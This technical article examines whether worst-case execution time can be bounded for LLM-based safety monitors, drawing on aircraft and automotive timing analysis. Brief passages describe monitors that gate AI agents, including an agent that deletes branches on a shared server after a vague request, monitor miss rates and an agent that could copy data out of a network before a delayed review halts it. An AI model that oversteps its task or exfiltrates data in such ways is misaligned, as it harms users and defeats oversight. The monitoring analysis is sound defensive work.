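# Can worst-case execution time be guaranteed for monitors built on large language models?

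## What a timing guarantee is and what an LLM monitor does

Worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a program can take on given hardware, over all inputs and starting states. It matters to engineers who build flight or engine controllers because a correct command can do harm if it comes too late. They rarely know the exact WCET, so they try to prove an upper limit on it. Such proofs work best for small programs with a fixed structure. A large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is not small, and its behaviour is hard to predict. Companies and researchers nevertheless use LLMs as monitors, which check what another system reads, writes or is about to do and return a verdict such as allow, block or escalate.

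An LLM monitor's running time can be bounded, at least in principle. The program that runs the LLM can cut it off after a fixed amount of text, and if the hardware takes a bounded time for each piece of text, the total time is bounded too. But this only bounds the time until the monitor stops, and people want a bound on the time until it gives a good verdict. Many monitors write out their reasoning before the verdict, which can take a few lines for one case and several pages for another. A limit long enough for the hardest cases can be too long to be useful, while a shorter one stops the LLM before it reaches a verdict in some cases.

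### Bounds and observed times

Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, set out the usual vocabulary in 2008. The longest observed time is the largest execution time that turned up in testing. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs and machine states, so this figure can lie below the WCET and never above it. A WCET bound comes from the other side. Engineers compute it, typically by analysing the program and a model of the processor without running anything, and it lies at or above the WCET. On a time axis the order is always:

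longest observed time ≤ WCET ≤ WCET bound

The true worst-case execution time (WCET) usually stays unknown, because nobody can run every input from every starting state. A bound is safe if the true WCET does not exceed it, and tight if it is close to the true WCET. A bound needs to be both, since a one-hour bound on a task that takes ten milliseconds is safe but useless.

Wilhelm and colleagues complained that the literature often confuses the WCET with estimates of it, and the same confusion appears in work on LLMs. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026), a project on LLM agents that work with a human driver, ran three sizes of the Llama 3 model 300 times each per scenario and used the slowest run time as the deadline. The deadlines were 186 ms for the smallest model, 250 ms for the middle one and 613 ms for the largest. These are only the longest observed times, and a later run could take longer.

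No general method can bound the running time of every program, because it would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by writing code in which every loop has a maximum number of iterations. An LLM also generates text in a loop, and the number of iterations depends on what it writes.

Execution time doesn't include the time a request spends waiting in a queue, which matters to the user of the verdict. Response time does, because it is measured from the request's arrival to the finished verdict. If a request waits for two seconds and then runs for one, its execution time is one second and its response time is three.

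### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

A deadline is the latest time at which the verdict is still useful. Engineers classify deadlines by what happens when one is missed.

Missing a hard deadline counts as a system failure. An airbag that inflates after the driver has hit the steering wheel has failed, even if its software otherwise worked well. *TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma, 2025) applies the same standard to LLMs in hard real-time systems, treating an answer that overruns its time budget as a system failure.

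With a firm deadline, the late result is worthless but the system carries on. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, give the example of an LLM agent that supervises the production of optical fibre. After each measurement it must accept the sample, reject it or keep tuning, and the next process step is due at a fixed time. If the answer comes late, the system rejects the sample. That may waste good fibre, but nothing breaks. (They call this deadline hard. In the three-way vocabulary it is firm.)

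A result that misses a soft deadline still has some value. If a chatbot holds back its reply for a content check and the check takes four seconds instead of one, the user is annoyed but still gets the reply. Operators of ordinary LLM services set soft deadlines: they aim to answer a certain share of requests within a target time, and they deliver the slow answers anyway.

Only a hard deadline strictly requires a WCET bound; averages and percentiles are enough for a soft one. Firm deadlines matter most for LLM monitors because engineers can often create them. If the system has a safe, simple action to take whenever the LLM is late, the LLM's deadline is firm even if the system's deadline is hard.

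A deadline can remove the most useful answers, as Barazandeh and colleagues found in 1,200 simulated accept-or-reject decisions. They let Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model, reason before answering, and then applied a deadline of 2.1 seconds to the recorded answers. The gain over simply rejecting the sample was about five times as large for late answers as for punctual ones. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) gained the most, but none of them arrived in time. The effect may not carry over to every model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose quick answers were already good, the team detected neither a benefit from reasoning nor any harm from short deadlines.

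### What the monitors check

Some LLM monitors watch LLM agents that carry out tasks by running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. The monitor checks shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run, but not file reads or edits inside the user's project. In a typical case for blocking, a user vaguely asks the agent to clean up old branches, and the agent lists the branches on the shared server and starts to delete them.

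Other monitors check the text going into or out of a chatbot. The monitor in *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes a user's message and a list of written policies, and decides for each policy whether the message violates it. The list can change from one request to the next, which changes how much text the monitor must read and write.

Work on vehicles and robots is at an earlier stage. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes putting LLMs inside runtime monitors, which are programs that check a running system against formal rules. For instance, an LLM trained on driving logs could predict that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian stands near a crossing, and the formal monitor could use that prediction to raise an alarm sooner. The paper also warns that LLM queries may exceed the time budgets of driving and medical robotics. *Large Language Models in the Loop*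 (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of LLMs in physical control systems, recommends a division of labour that limits the harm from slow queries. The LLM adjusts goals and constraints every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the machine stable from one millisecond to the next. If a call to the LLM times out, the last setting stays in force, which is acceptable only while that setting still suits the situation.

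### Verdicts in one token and verdicts after reasoning

Some LLM monitors give their verdict in a single token, such as yes or no, while others first generate a chain of reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran a range of monitors on the same hardware and recorded their average output length, average time and F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

| Monitor | Output tokens | Seconds per verdict | F1 (%) |
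|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9b | 1.0 | 1.32 | 55.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8b | 3.4 | 0.83 | 74.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning off | 116.2 | 2.64 | 89.3 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning where needed | 669.1 | 7.45 | 90.3 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on | 1,069.1 | 11.55 | 89.7 |
| SafeGuard-20b, low effort | 198.8 | 8.12 | 90.5 |
| SafeGuard-20b, medium effort | 570.1 | 22.12 | 90.0 |
| SafeGuard-20b, high effort | 1,599.7 | 62.97 | 82.0 |

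The same SafeGuard model takes an average of either eight seconds or more than a minute to return a verdict, depending on one setting. Some verdicts took longer than these averages.

How much reasoning improves a monitor is less clear. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports that monitors that reason significantly outperform those that only classify, but take too long to be practical for heavy traffic. In the table, though, AdaGuard gains less than half a point when it always reasons, and SafeGuard gets worse at high effort. If a monitor with a short, fixed answer is nearly as good for a given job, most of the timing problem goes away, so a designer should check this before trying to bound execution time.

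Developers have also tried to keep the reasoning while reducing the delay. Sai and colleagues trained a monitor to reason in its internal numerical states instead of in written text. It was as accurate as a monitor that writes out its reasoning, and it ran 12.9 times as fast. *RealGuard* (2026) takes the same approach, and its version with 8 billion parameters needs about 57 ms, against 792 ms for a written-reasoning monitor of that size. The monitor in *Protect* (2025) gives the label first and the explanation afterwards, with a median time to the label of 65 ms for text. This suits an operator who wants an explanation on file, but the explanation cannot improve the label because it comes later.

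Anthropic combines both kinds. The first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in one token. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons. On 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. The second stage also let more overreach through, raising the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases. The average delay is low because most actions never reach the second stage, but a worst-case bound has to cover both stages in sequence because actions that look dangerous go through both.

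### When a late verdict matters

In Anthropic's design, the action waits for the monitor's verdict. A slow monitor delays the agent and costs money but does no damage, because a shell command can usually wait. But a physical process usually continues while the monitor runs. A car at 100 km/h covers about 17 metres in the 613 ms that the largest model in *Agentic Driving Coach* needed in its slowest run. In such settings, even a monitor that blocks a command until it reaches a verdict needs a deadline based on the physics of the process.

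Other monitors let the action go ahead and review it afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this type of monitoring for models in training and testing. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers behind such an alert: detectors that read the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and finally people. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, its stop system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene.

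If every step used its full time allowance, a little over an hour could pass between the first sign and the halt. That delay doesn't matter for a log that someone reads to improve next month's training, but an agent copying data out of a network could easily finish in that time. Later review therefore still has a deadline, though a looser one. How much looser depends on how fast the harm builds up and whether anyone can undo it.

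### Where the time goes

An LLM produces text one token at a time. When a request reaches the front of the queue, the model first runs the whole prompt through all its layers. This first forward pass, called prefill, yields the first output token. Each later pass, called a decode step, takes the latest token and yields one more. To avoid redoing the work on earlier tokens, the system stores intermediate results for them in the KV cache, which every decode step reads and extends. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or hits a maximum length. An answer of N tokens thus takes one prefill and N − 1 decode steps:

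response time = waiting + prefill + (N − 1) decode steps

Here N is the number of tokens up to and including the verdict, so it excludes any explanation that follows. For a monitor that answers in one token, N is 1 and the last term is zero, leaving only waiting and prefill. This helps explain how ShieldGemma can be slower with one token than LlamaGuard with three or four.

For monitors that reason, decoding takes most of the time. Between low and high effort, SafeGuard's average output grows by about 1,400 tokens and its average time by about 55 seconds, or roughly 0.04 seconds per token. At that rate, decoding accounts for nearly all of the 63 seconds at high effort, and everything before the first token takes less than one second. A bound based on a token cap can be very loose. Barazandeh and colleagues capped their commercial models' answers at 16,000 tokens, which would allow more than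 ten minutes at SafeGuard's rate.

The decode steps are not all equally long. Fan and colleagues counted the arithmetic in each phase and found that prefill work grows with the square of the prompt length, while the work in a decode step grows in proportion to the length of the KV cache. If a step with k tokens in the cache takes pk + q seconds, where p and q depend on the model and the hardware, then after a prompt of L tokens all the decode steps together take

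(N − 1)(pL + q) + p(N − 1)(N − 2)/2

The second part comes from the answer's own tokens accumulating in the cache. Doubling an answer's length therefore somewhat more than doubles the decoding time, and a safe bound has to account for the time taken by late steps as well as early ones.

This model of execution time leaves out waiting, which on a shared machine can determine whether an answer meets its deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The machine's total output tripled, but the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, because answers started later and were generated at about half the speed. The model could generate roughly 1,500 tokens per answer before the deadline with 8 requests, and about 600 with 56.

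The formula gives a safe total if it uses safe bounds for waiting, prefill, the longest decode step and N, which multiplies the decode time. Each bound must also hold under the conditions that the other terms create. A decode time measured on an idle machine is a poor guide to decode time on a crowded one, and a bound on waiting depends on how long the requests ahead in the queue will run, and so on their N. N is the only one of the four that can't be determined by studying the hardware, because nobody knows it until the model has finished writing.

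## How execution time is bounded in aircraft and car software

Flight and engine controllers also run loops, and the time a loop takes is again the time of one round multiplied by the number of rounds. But here engineers can usually work out the maximum number of rounds from the code. With that number and a model of the processor, they can compute a WCET bound without running the program. Aircraft makers use this method, called static analysis, for their most critical software. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of the Airbus A380's fly-by-wire system, in which computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

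Engineers check timing at two levels. At the code level, they bound the execution time of each task (a piece of software that runs as a unit) as if it had the machine to itself. At the scheduling level, they work out how long the task may have to wait for others. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* (Kaestner, Huembert and colleagues, 2025) treats both levels as necessary for showing that tasks meet their deadlines. Safety standards such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars require developers to show that tasks meet their deadlines.

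Engineers could time a task's worst case in a single run if they knew the worst input and the worst starting state, but they rarely know either. Even a task that reads only four 16-bit sensor values has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take more than 500,000 years to test at a million per second. Static analysis instead computes with descriptions that cover all possible runs at once.

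### Rebuilding the program's structure

Most tools start from the machine code, because the compiler may have rearranged or removed parts of the source code. The tool groups the instructions into basic blocks, which are sequences that the processor always enters at the first instruction and leaves at the last. It then records which blocks can follow which in a control-flow graph. Every run of the program is a path through this graph.

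Some jumps are hard to trace because the program computes the target address while it runs, for instance when it picks one of several functions from a table. If the tool can't find all the possible targets, an engineer has to list them. A missing target would leave part of the program out of the graph, and the bound would not cover that part.

Next, the tool bounds the number of iterations of each loop. It works out the range of values each variable can have at each point in the program. Bound-T, a tool first written for spacecraft software, uses these ranges to look for a loop counter, a variable that changes in the same direction in every iteration. If the counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 each time and the loop ends when it reaches 10, the loop has ten iterations.

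When the number of times a loop runs depends on the input, such as the length of a message, the programmer may have to supply the maximum. Kirner and Puschner's *Classification of WCET Analysis Techniques* lists a bound on every loop as part of the minimum information any WCET analysis needs. It also notes that a wrong description of the program's paths can make the calculated WCET lower than the true one. If the programmer specifies a maximum message length of 64 bytes and a 100-byte message arrives, the bound no longer holds. Recursion, where a function calls itself, also needs a maximum depth, and some tools reject it.

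The graph usually contains paths that no run can take. Suppose a program does one slow calculation at speeds above 200 km/h and another at speeds below 100 km/h. The graph has a path through both calculations, although no speed leads to both. Leaving the path in is safe, since it can only raise the bound, but removing it makes the bound tighter. Some tools find impossible paths from the ranges of the variables, and programmers can point out others.

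### Modelling the processor

The tool now needs a time for each basic block. For early processors, engineers could add up the instruction times listed in the manual. On a modern processor, the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what ran before it. One reason is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and instructions. Reading an item from the cache (a hit) is much faster than fetching it from main memory (a miss). Another reason is the pipeline, which lets the processor work on several instructions at once, so one instruction can delay another.

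The tool can't simulate every possible state of the cache and the pipeline, so it uses abstract interpretation, which simulates the program on descriptions that each stand for many states. For the cache, the description can be a list of the items that are certain to be in it. Suppose one side of a branch loads items x and y, and the other loads x and z. After the two sides meet again, only x is certain to be in the cache. The tool can count the next use of x as a hit, but has to allow for a miss on y and z. Some of those accesses will be hits, which makes the bound looser but still safe.

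Loops need more care, because the first iteration often differs from the rest. If the slowest case occurs in only one of 100 iterations and the others take half as long, assuming the slowest time for every iteration nearly doubles the bound. Tools therefore analyse the same block separately for different situations, such as the first iteration and all later ones.

All of this depends on an accurate model of the processor, and manufacturers often don't publish enough detail to build one. Reymond, Amalou and Puaut make this complaint in the proceedings of the *22nd International Workshop on Worst-Case Execution Time Analysis*, edited by Carle (2024). Even with good documentation, engineers have to check the model, usually by comparing its predictions with measurements. Wilhelm and colleagues note that such tests can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none.

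### A worked example

Once each block has a time, the tool looks for the longest path. For example, a function might check ten sensor readings, raising an alarm at the first one above a limit and adding all the others to a running total. This function has seven basic blocks, and the times here are invented.

| Block | What it does | Cycles per run |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set up | 4 |
| B | Test whether any readings are left | 3 |
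| C | Examine the reading | 5 |
| D | Raise the alarm | 20 |
| E | Add the reading to the total | 6 |
| F | Move to the next reading | 2 |
| G | Return | 3 |

The program goes through either D or E in each round, so the graph contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths with ten rounds. Listing them all is feasible here but becomes impractical in larger programs, because each new branch can double the number. Li and Malik's *Performance Analysis of Embedded Software Using Implicit Path Enumeration* (1995) avoids listing paths by considering only how often each block runs, not the order in which the blocks run.

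Let a be the number of times that block A runs, b the number for block B, and so on. The total time in cycles is

4a + 3b + 5c + 20d + 6e + 2f + 3g

The tool looks for the whole numbers that make this sum as large as possible while respecting the structure of the graph:

- a = 1 and g = 1, because the function starts once and returns once.
- b = a + f, because the program reaches the test either from the set-up or from the end of a round.
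- b = c + g, because after the test it either examines a reading or returns.
- c = d + e and f = d + e, because each round goes through either D or E and then on to F.
- c ≤ 10, because there are ten readings.

The sum is largest when d = 10 and e = 0, which means the function raises the alarm in every round. Blocks C and F then run ten times each, and block B runs eleven times because the program must also run the test that ends the loop. The bound is 4 + 33 + 50 + 200 + 20 + 3 = 310 cycles.

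This bound is safe but too high, because the function raises the alarm only at the first high reading. The graph doesn't contain that fact, so the programmer adds it as the constraint d ≤ 1. The largest sum now has d = 1 and e = 9, and the bound drops to 184 cycles.

The loop bound is different because the calculation fails without it. If the tool drops c ≤ 10, it can add rounds without limit, and the sum has no maximum.

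The times in the table assume that the loop's instructions are already in the cache. If they aren't, the processor has to load them in the first round, which takes, say, 25 more cycles. A tool that treats all rounds alike has to add 25 cycles to each of the ten, which gives a bound of 434 cycles. Li and Malik suggested treating the first round as a separate block, so that the tool adds the 25 cycles only once. The bound is then 209 cycles, or about two microseconds on a processor that runs 100 million cycles per second.

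Finding the best whole numbers under such constraints is called integer linear programming. The computation time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, though Li and Malik never saw this in their experiments. A quick approximate answer can't replace the exact one, because a solution below the maximum would give a bound that is too low. Bounding execution time this way is called implicit path enumeration, and Reymond and colleagues still described it as the common choice in 2024.

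### Why the code has to be restricted

The method needs a limit on how many times each loop can repeat, and no tool can find these limits for every program. A program stops on a given input exactly when its running time on that input has a bound, so a tool that could always tell whether a bound exists could also tell whether the program stops. Deciding whether a program stops is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it.

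The proof does not rule out tools that work on restricted code. Li and Malik list three restrictions from earlier research that make the problem solvable: no recursion, no data structures that change size while the program runs, and a limit on every loop. A special programming language, such as Real-Time Euclid, can enforce these restrictions. Li and Malik thought it more practical to keep an ordinary language and have programmers annotate their loops, because of the high costs of a new language.

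Programmers can also add a limit to a loop that has none. For example, if a calculation repeats until its answer is accurate enough, they can make it stop after at most 20 rounds. The rest of the software then has to handle a result that may not be good enough, as it would with an LLM that is cut off.

Restricted code can still be hard to analyse. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that a tool may lose much of its precision when it can't determine which data or function a pointer refers to. The tool must then account for every possibility, including slow ones that never occur.

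### When a cache hit makes the program slower

On many processors, a delay at one point can save more time later, which engineers call a timing anomaly. The worked example assumed that a cache miss is worse than a hit, but on these processors that isn't always true. A tool that doesn't know which will occur therefore can't safely assume the slower outcome.

Wilhelm and colleagues describe a case on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, an embedded processor, which they take from Heckmann, Langenbach and colleagues (2003), in *The influence of processor architecture on the design and the results of WCET tools*. When the ColdFire reaches a branch whose condition it hasn't evaluated yet, it predicts which way the program will go and starts to fetch instructions from there. Suppose the prediction is wrong:

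- If the first instruction on the wrong path is in the cache, the processor gets it at once and continues along that path. It loads further instructions from main memory, and these overwrite parts of the cache that the program will soon need. Once the condition is known, the processor has to go back and reload what it lost.
- If the first instruction is not in the cache, the processor has to wait for it. Meanwhile it finishes evaluating the condition and abandons the wrong path before it can do more damage.

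If each load from main memory takes 25 cycles, a cache miss adds 25 cycles, while a hit adds 75 if it leads the processor to overwrite three needed items that it must then reload. A tool that always assumed a miss would compute a bound that is too low.

The ColdFire's rule for replacing cache contents is another source of anomalies, because it can leave the cache in a better state after a miss than after a hit (Reineke, Wachter and colleagues, *A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies*). Researchers still disagree about how to define an anomaly. Binder's *Timing Anomalies* (2023) compares the definitions and detection procedures of at least seven earlier works and then proposes a new definition.

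On such processors, the tool has to follow both outcomes whenever it can't tell whether a memory access is a hit or a miss. Twenty unresolved accesses in a row could produce about a million combinations, unless the tool can merge some of them. If engineers know the maximum number of cycles by which an anomaly can delay the program, the tool can follow only the slower outcome and add that number at the end. But Gebhard (2010) notes in *Timing Anomalies Reloaded* that there is no general way to compute this maximum.

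For some processors no such number exists. Gebhard gives the example of a cache that holds two items and always discards the most recently used one. A program reads items a and b in turn. If the cache starts empty, the first two reads miss and all later ones hit. If it instead starts with a and an unrelated item c, with a the more recently used, the first read of a hits. Then b replaces a, a replaces b, and so on, while c stays in the cache because it is never used. Every read after the first misses. After 1,000 reads, at 25 extra cycles per miss, the run that started with a hit is almost 25,000 cycles behind, and the gap keeps growing, which engineers call a domino effect.

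Simple processors can have timing anomalies too. Gebhard found one in the fairly simple LEON2 and estimated that it can raise the computed bound by up to 20%. The ARM7 has none, so a tool can safely follow only the slower outcome each time. Engineers who need a tight bound therefore have a reason to choose a slower but more predictable processor.

### How tight the bounds are

Since the true WCET is usually unknown, researchers judge a bound by comparing it with the longest observed time. Wilhelm and colleagues report that in industrial case studies on processors without a cache, the bounds were mostly 5% to 15% above the measured times.

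Caches make execution time harder to bound. In 1995, when a cache miss took 4 cycles, a study found that worst-case execution time was overestimated by 20% to 30%. In 2002 a miss took about 25 cycles and the overestimate was 15%. By 2005 a miss could take 60 to 200 cycles, and the overestimate was 30% to 50%. The tools had improved a great deal in those ten years, but processors had become so much faster than memory that each possible miss added far more to the bound.

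The programs were also small. Where the survey gives the size of the machine code, the largest program analysed in one run was 80 kilobytes. Analysis might take a few minutes for a simple processor, but it took about a day for a complex program on a complex processor.

### Measurement and hybrid methods

Because static analysis is so much work, many companies measure execution time instead. Wilhelm and colleagues described measurement in 2008 as the common method in most parts of industry. Engineers run the task on the real hardware and use the longest observed time as the estimate. This needs no model of the processor, but the estimate can be lower than the true worst case.

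Suppose that the function with ten readings is tested only with normal readings and with its instructions already in the cache. Every run then takes 170 cycles. Rapita Systems, a company that sells timing tools, mentions the practice of adding a safety margin, for example 20%, to the longest observed time, which here gives 204 cycles. But a run with one high reading and an empty cache takes 209 cycles, so the estimate is too low. The engineers could not have worked out from the 170-cycle measurements how large the margin had to be.

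More tests reduce this risk but don't remove it. Engineers could try to start every test from the worst hardware state, but timing anomalies make that state very hard to identify. In Gebhard's example, the program runs much faster from an empty cache than from a full one, even though an empty cache seems like the natural choice for the worst state.

Hybrid methods measure short pieces of the program and then use the control-flow graph to find the slowest combination. Suppose one test of the example function includes a high reading but starts with the instructions in the cache, and takes 184 cycles. Another has normal readings but starts with an empty cache, and takes 195. Neither test reaches the worst case, but a hybrid tool that treats the first round separately can combine the slow alarm from the first test with the slow load from the second to get 209.

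This covers paths that nobody tested, but only if each piece was slow in at least one test. If no test had started with an empty cache, the hybrid result would have been 184 cycles, which is too low. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore call the results of such tools estimates, except on processors with simple timing. (Some tools, including Rapita's RapiTime, also compute a probability distribution of execution times.)

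Rapita Systems argues that static tools are too pessimistic and cannot accurately model complex chips such as multicore processors. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a hybrid tool, but the lack of published processor details supports the argument. Rapita also claims that hybrid tools are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, which is harder to accept because their results still depend on the choice of tests.

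Reymond and colleagues tried another way to do without a processor model. They measured about 30,000 basic blocks on a simple low-power processor and trained machine-learning models to predict the execution times of new ones. In their experiments, the predictions were accurate and never too low. That is encouraging, but the experiments don't rule out a prediction that is too low for a block they didn't test.

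### Interference between processor cores

The discussion so far applies to a task that runs alone on the processor. Most modern chips have several cores that run programs at the same time and share parts of the hardware, often including the connection to main memory. A program on one core can delay a program on another by occupying that connection or by replacing the other program's data in a shared cache.

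Suppose four cores take turns to use main memory, and each access takes 10 cycles. If a core first has to wait for the other three, its access takes 40 cycles in total. A program that does little except read memory could then take four times as long as it does alone. Maiza, Rihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey of Timing Verification Techniques for Multi-Core Real-Time Systems* that assuming the longest delay for every access can multiply the bound by the number of cores or more. In that case, engineers can guarantee no more work from the whole chip than from one of its cores running alone.

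Engineers could get a tighter bound by analysing exactly what the other cores do and when. But the number of ways the programs can overlap grows so fast that the analysis becomes impractical. A change to any program could also alter the bounds for all the others.

The alternative is to isolate the cores from each other. For example, the hardware can give each core fixed time slots for memory access. The delay then doesn't depend on what the other cores are doing, so engineers can analyse each core separately. This wastes capacity, because a slot goes unused when its core has nothing to fetch.

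Isolation also protects against deliberate interference. Wrisley, Guanciale and colleagues warn that shared hardware allows denial-of-service attacks, in which a program on one core deliberately slows down a program on another. Measuring a task's delay while ordinary programs run gives little indication of how long a hostile program could make it wait.

### From execution time to response time

A task with a safe WCET bound can still miss its deadline if it has to wait too long for other tasks. On a single core, engineers often give each task a fixed priority. When a task with a higher priority arrives, it interrupts the one that is running. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, show how to compute the longest response time, R, of a task under this scheme:

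R = C + B + the sum of ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ over all tasks j with a higher priority

C is the task's own WCET bound. B is the longest time that a lower-priority task can delay it, for instance by using data that both need. Cⱼ is the WCET bound of a higher-priority task j, and Tⱼ is the shortest time between two of its arrivals. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, so ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is the maximum number of times task j can interrupt before the task finishes.

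R appears on both sides, because a task that takes longer gives others more time to interrupt it. Engineers solve the equation by starting at R = 0 and inserting each result on the right-hand side until it stops changing. Audsley and colleagues give an example with two tasks, measured in clock ticks:

| Task | WCET bound | Shortest time between arrivals | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 3 | 12 | 8 |
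| Low priority | 6 | 20 | 10 |

Neither task blocks the other through shared data, so B is zero. For the low-priority task, the first result is 6, its own execution time. In 6 ticks the high-priority task can interrupt once, which adds 3 and gives 9. In 9 ticks it can still interrupt only once, so the result stays at 9. The low-priority task therefore always meets its deadline of 10.

The result depends on every number in the table, so an unsafe WCET bound for one task can make another task late. If the high-priority task could really take 5 ticks instead of 3, the low-priority task could need 11 ticks and miss its deadline, even though its own bound was correct.

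Irregular arrivals can do the same. Suppose the high-priority task must wait for a message that takes from 0 to 4 ticks to arrive. If one message takes 4 ticks and the next arrives immediately, the task's two starts are 8 ticks apart instead of 12. It can then interrupt the low-priority task twice. The low-priority task's response time rises from 9 to 12 ticks, so it misses its deadline even though the code and processor are unchanged. Audsley and colleagues account for this by adding the possible delay to R before dividing by Tⱼ.

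### What the method assumes

A guarantee of this kind holds only under four conditions:

- **Known code.** Engineers have the final machine code, and the control-flow graph includes everything it can execute. If anyone changes the program or compiles it differently, they have to repeat the analysis.
- **Bounded loops.** Every loop and every recursion has a maximum that someone can state before the program runs and that holds for all permitted inputs. To be useful, it also has to be reasonably close to the number of rounds the program really needs.
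- **A hardware timing model.** The model never predicts a shorter time than the real processor can take, whatever state the processor starts in. It has to cover the memory as well as the processor, along with any timing anomalies.
- **Bounded interference.** There is a limit to how much programs on other cores can slow the task down. On its own core, there is a limit to how long other tasks can run or hold it up, and to how often they can arrive.

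## Bounding a single pass through a neural network

A single forward pass through a neural network is easier to bound than most programs because engineers know in advance how many times each loop will run, and few branches depend on the data. Researchers have used this to compute WCET bounds for several small networks. No published work appears to give such a bound for a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, although the same reasoning applies if the prompt length is fixed. The main obstacle is size, because processors simple enough to analyse are far too slow for models with billions of parameters.

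### Why the loops have known lengths

In the simplest kind of layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A program can compute this with two nested loops. The outer loop runs once for each output, and the inner loop multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. A layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs needs 5,000 multiplications, whatever values the inputs have.

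Each sum then goes through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. This may add a branch that depends on the data, but both paths are so short that assuming the slower one every time hardly raises the bound.

Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, used this regularity to bound the worst-case execution time of the controller for a small self-driving racing car. Their program, Keras2C, turns a trained network into plain C code that can run only that network. They compiled the code for Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, and computed the bound with an existing tool.

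The car's controller has to produce a command every 100 ms, during which the car travels 24 cm at top speed. The controller's network has 24,320 connections, and the bound on its execution time was 82.83 ms at 50 MHz, so it always meets the deadline. This result depends on fixed-point numbers, which store fractions as scaled integers. With floating-point operations, whose execution times are hard to predict, the bound rose to 3,235 ms.

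The team also bounded the execution time of LeNet-5, an early image classifier with 60,000 parameters, at 752 ms using fixed-point arithmetic. That is nine times the bound for the car's network, because an image network applies the same weights at many positions in the picture.

Ordinary AI software is much harder to analyse. TensorFlow Lite, a common program for running networks on small devices, needs an operating system and cleans up its memory in the background. Pearce and colleagues ran the car's network on a Raspberry Pi a million times each with TensorFlow Lite and Keras2C. TensorFlow Lite took 0.096 ms on average, about a tenth of Keras2C's 0.98 ms, but its longest observed time was 2.27 ms, compared with 1.40 ms for Keras2C.

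Patmos is one of several processors that researchers call time-predictable. *Worst-Case Performance for Real-Time Systems* (Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this property is hard to quantify for a processor on its own. It proposes comparing the WCET bounds that a processor, a compiler and an analysis tool achieve together on a standard set of programs. The racing car example supports this view, since changing only the number format made the bound 39 times as high on the same processor.

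### ACETONE and a larger image network

Work on aircraft software follows a similar approach. *ACETONE* introduced a code generator in 2022 that turns trained networks into C code for one processor core. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extended it to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. They argue that this suits aviation, which is moving to multicore processors but isn't ready for dedicated AI accelerators.

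ACETONE sorts the layers so that each one comes after the layers that supply its input, then fills in a C template for each layer and reserves all the memory in advance. The static analysis tool OTAWA computes a bound on each layer's worst-case execution time. ACETONE handles convolutional networks, such as image classifiers, and networks made of fully connected layers, but not transformers.

The team tested it on a network modelled on the image classifier GoogLeNet. The network begins with two large convolutions, which slide small filters over the image, followed by two modules with four parallel branches each.

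| Part of the network | WCET bound on one core (billion cycles) |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 8.16 |
| Second convolution | 15.9 |
| First module with parallel branches | 2.02 |
| Second module with parallel branches | 2.77 |
| Everything else | 0.18 |
| Total | 29.0 |

On one core the layers run one after another, so the bound for the network is the sum of the layer bounds, 2.90 × 10¹⁰ cycles. At 100 million cycles per second, that is almost five minutes.

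With four cores, ACETONE assigns layers to cores before the program runs. A core that needs a result from another core waits in a loop until a flag in memory changes. The schedule limits this wait because every earlier layer has a bounded execution time, although the loop itself has no iteration limit. At each of these synchronization points, the team used the latest time at which any of the cores could arrive.

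The bound for four cores was 2.68 × 10¹⁰ cycles, only 8% lower than the bound for one core. The two large convolutions make up 83% of the single-core total, and this schedule doesn't divide them between cores. In the part with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues then ran the code on a Texas Instruments chip and measured 2.42 × 10⁹ cycles on one core and 2.22 × 10⁹ on four. OTAWA has no model of that chip, so they had computed the bounds for a different ARM processor. They warn that the measurements cannot be compared with the bounds, which are about twelve times as large. The measurements therefore can't show whether the bounds are tight or even safe, and the chip that ran the network has no proven bound.

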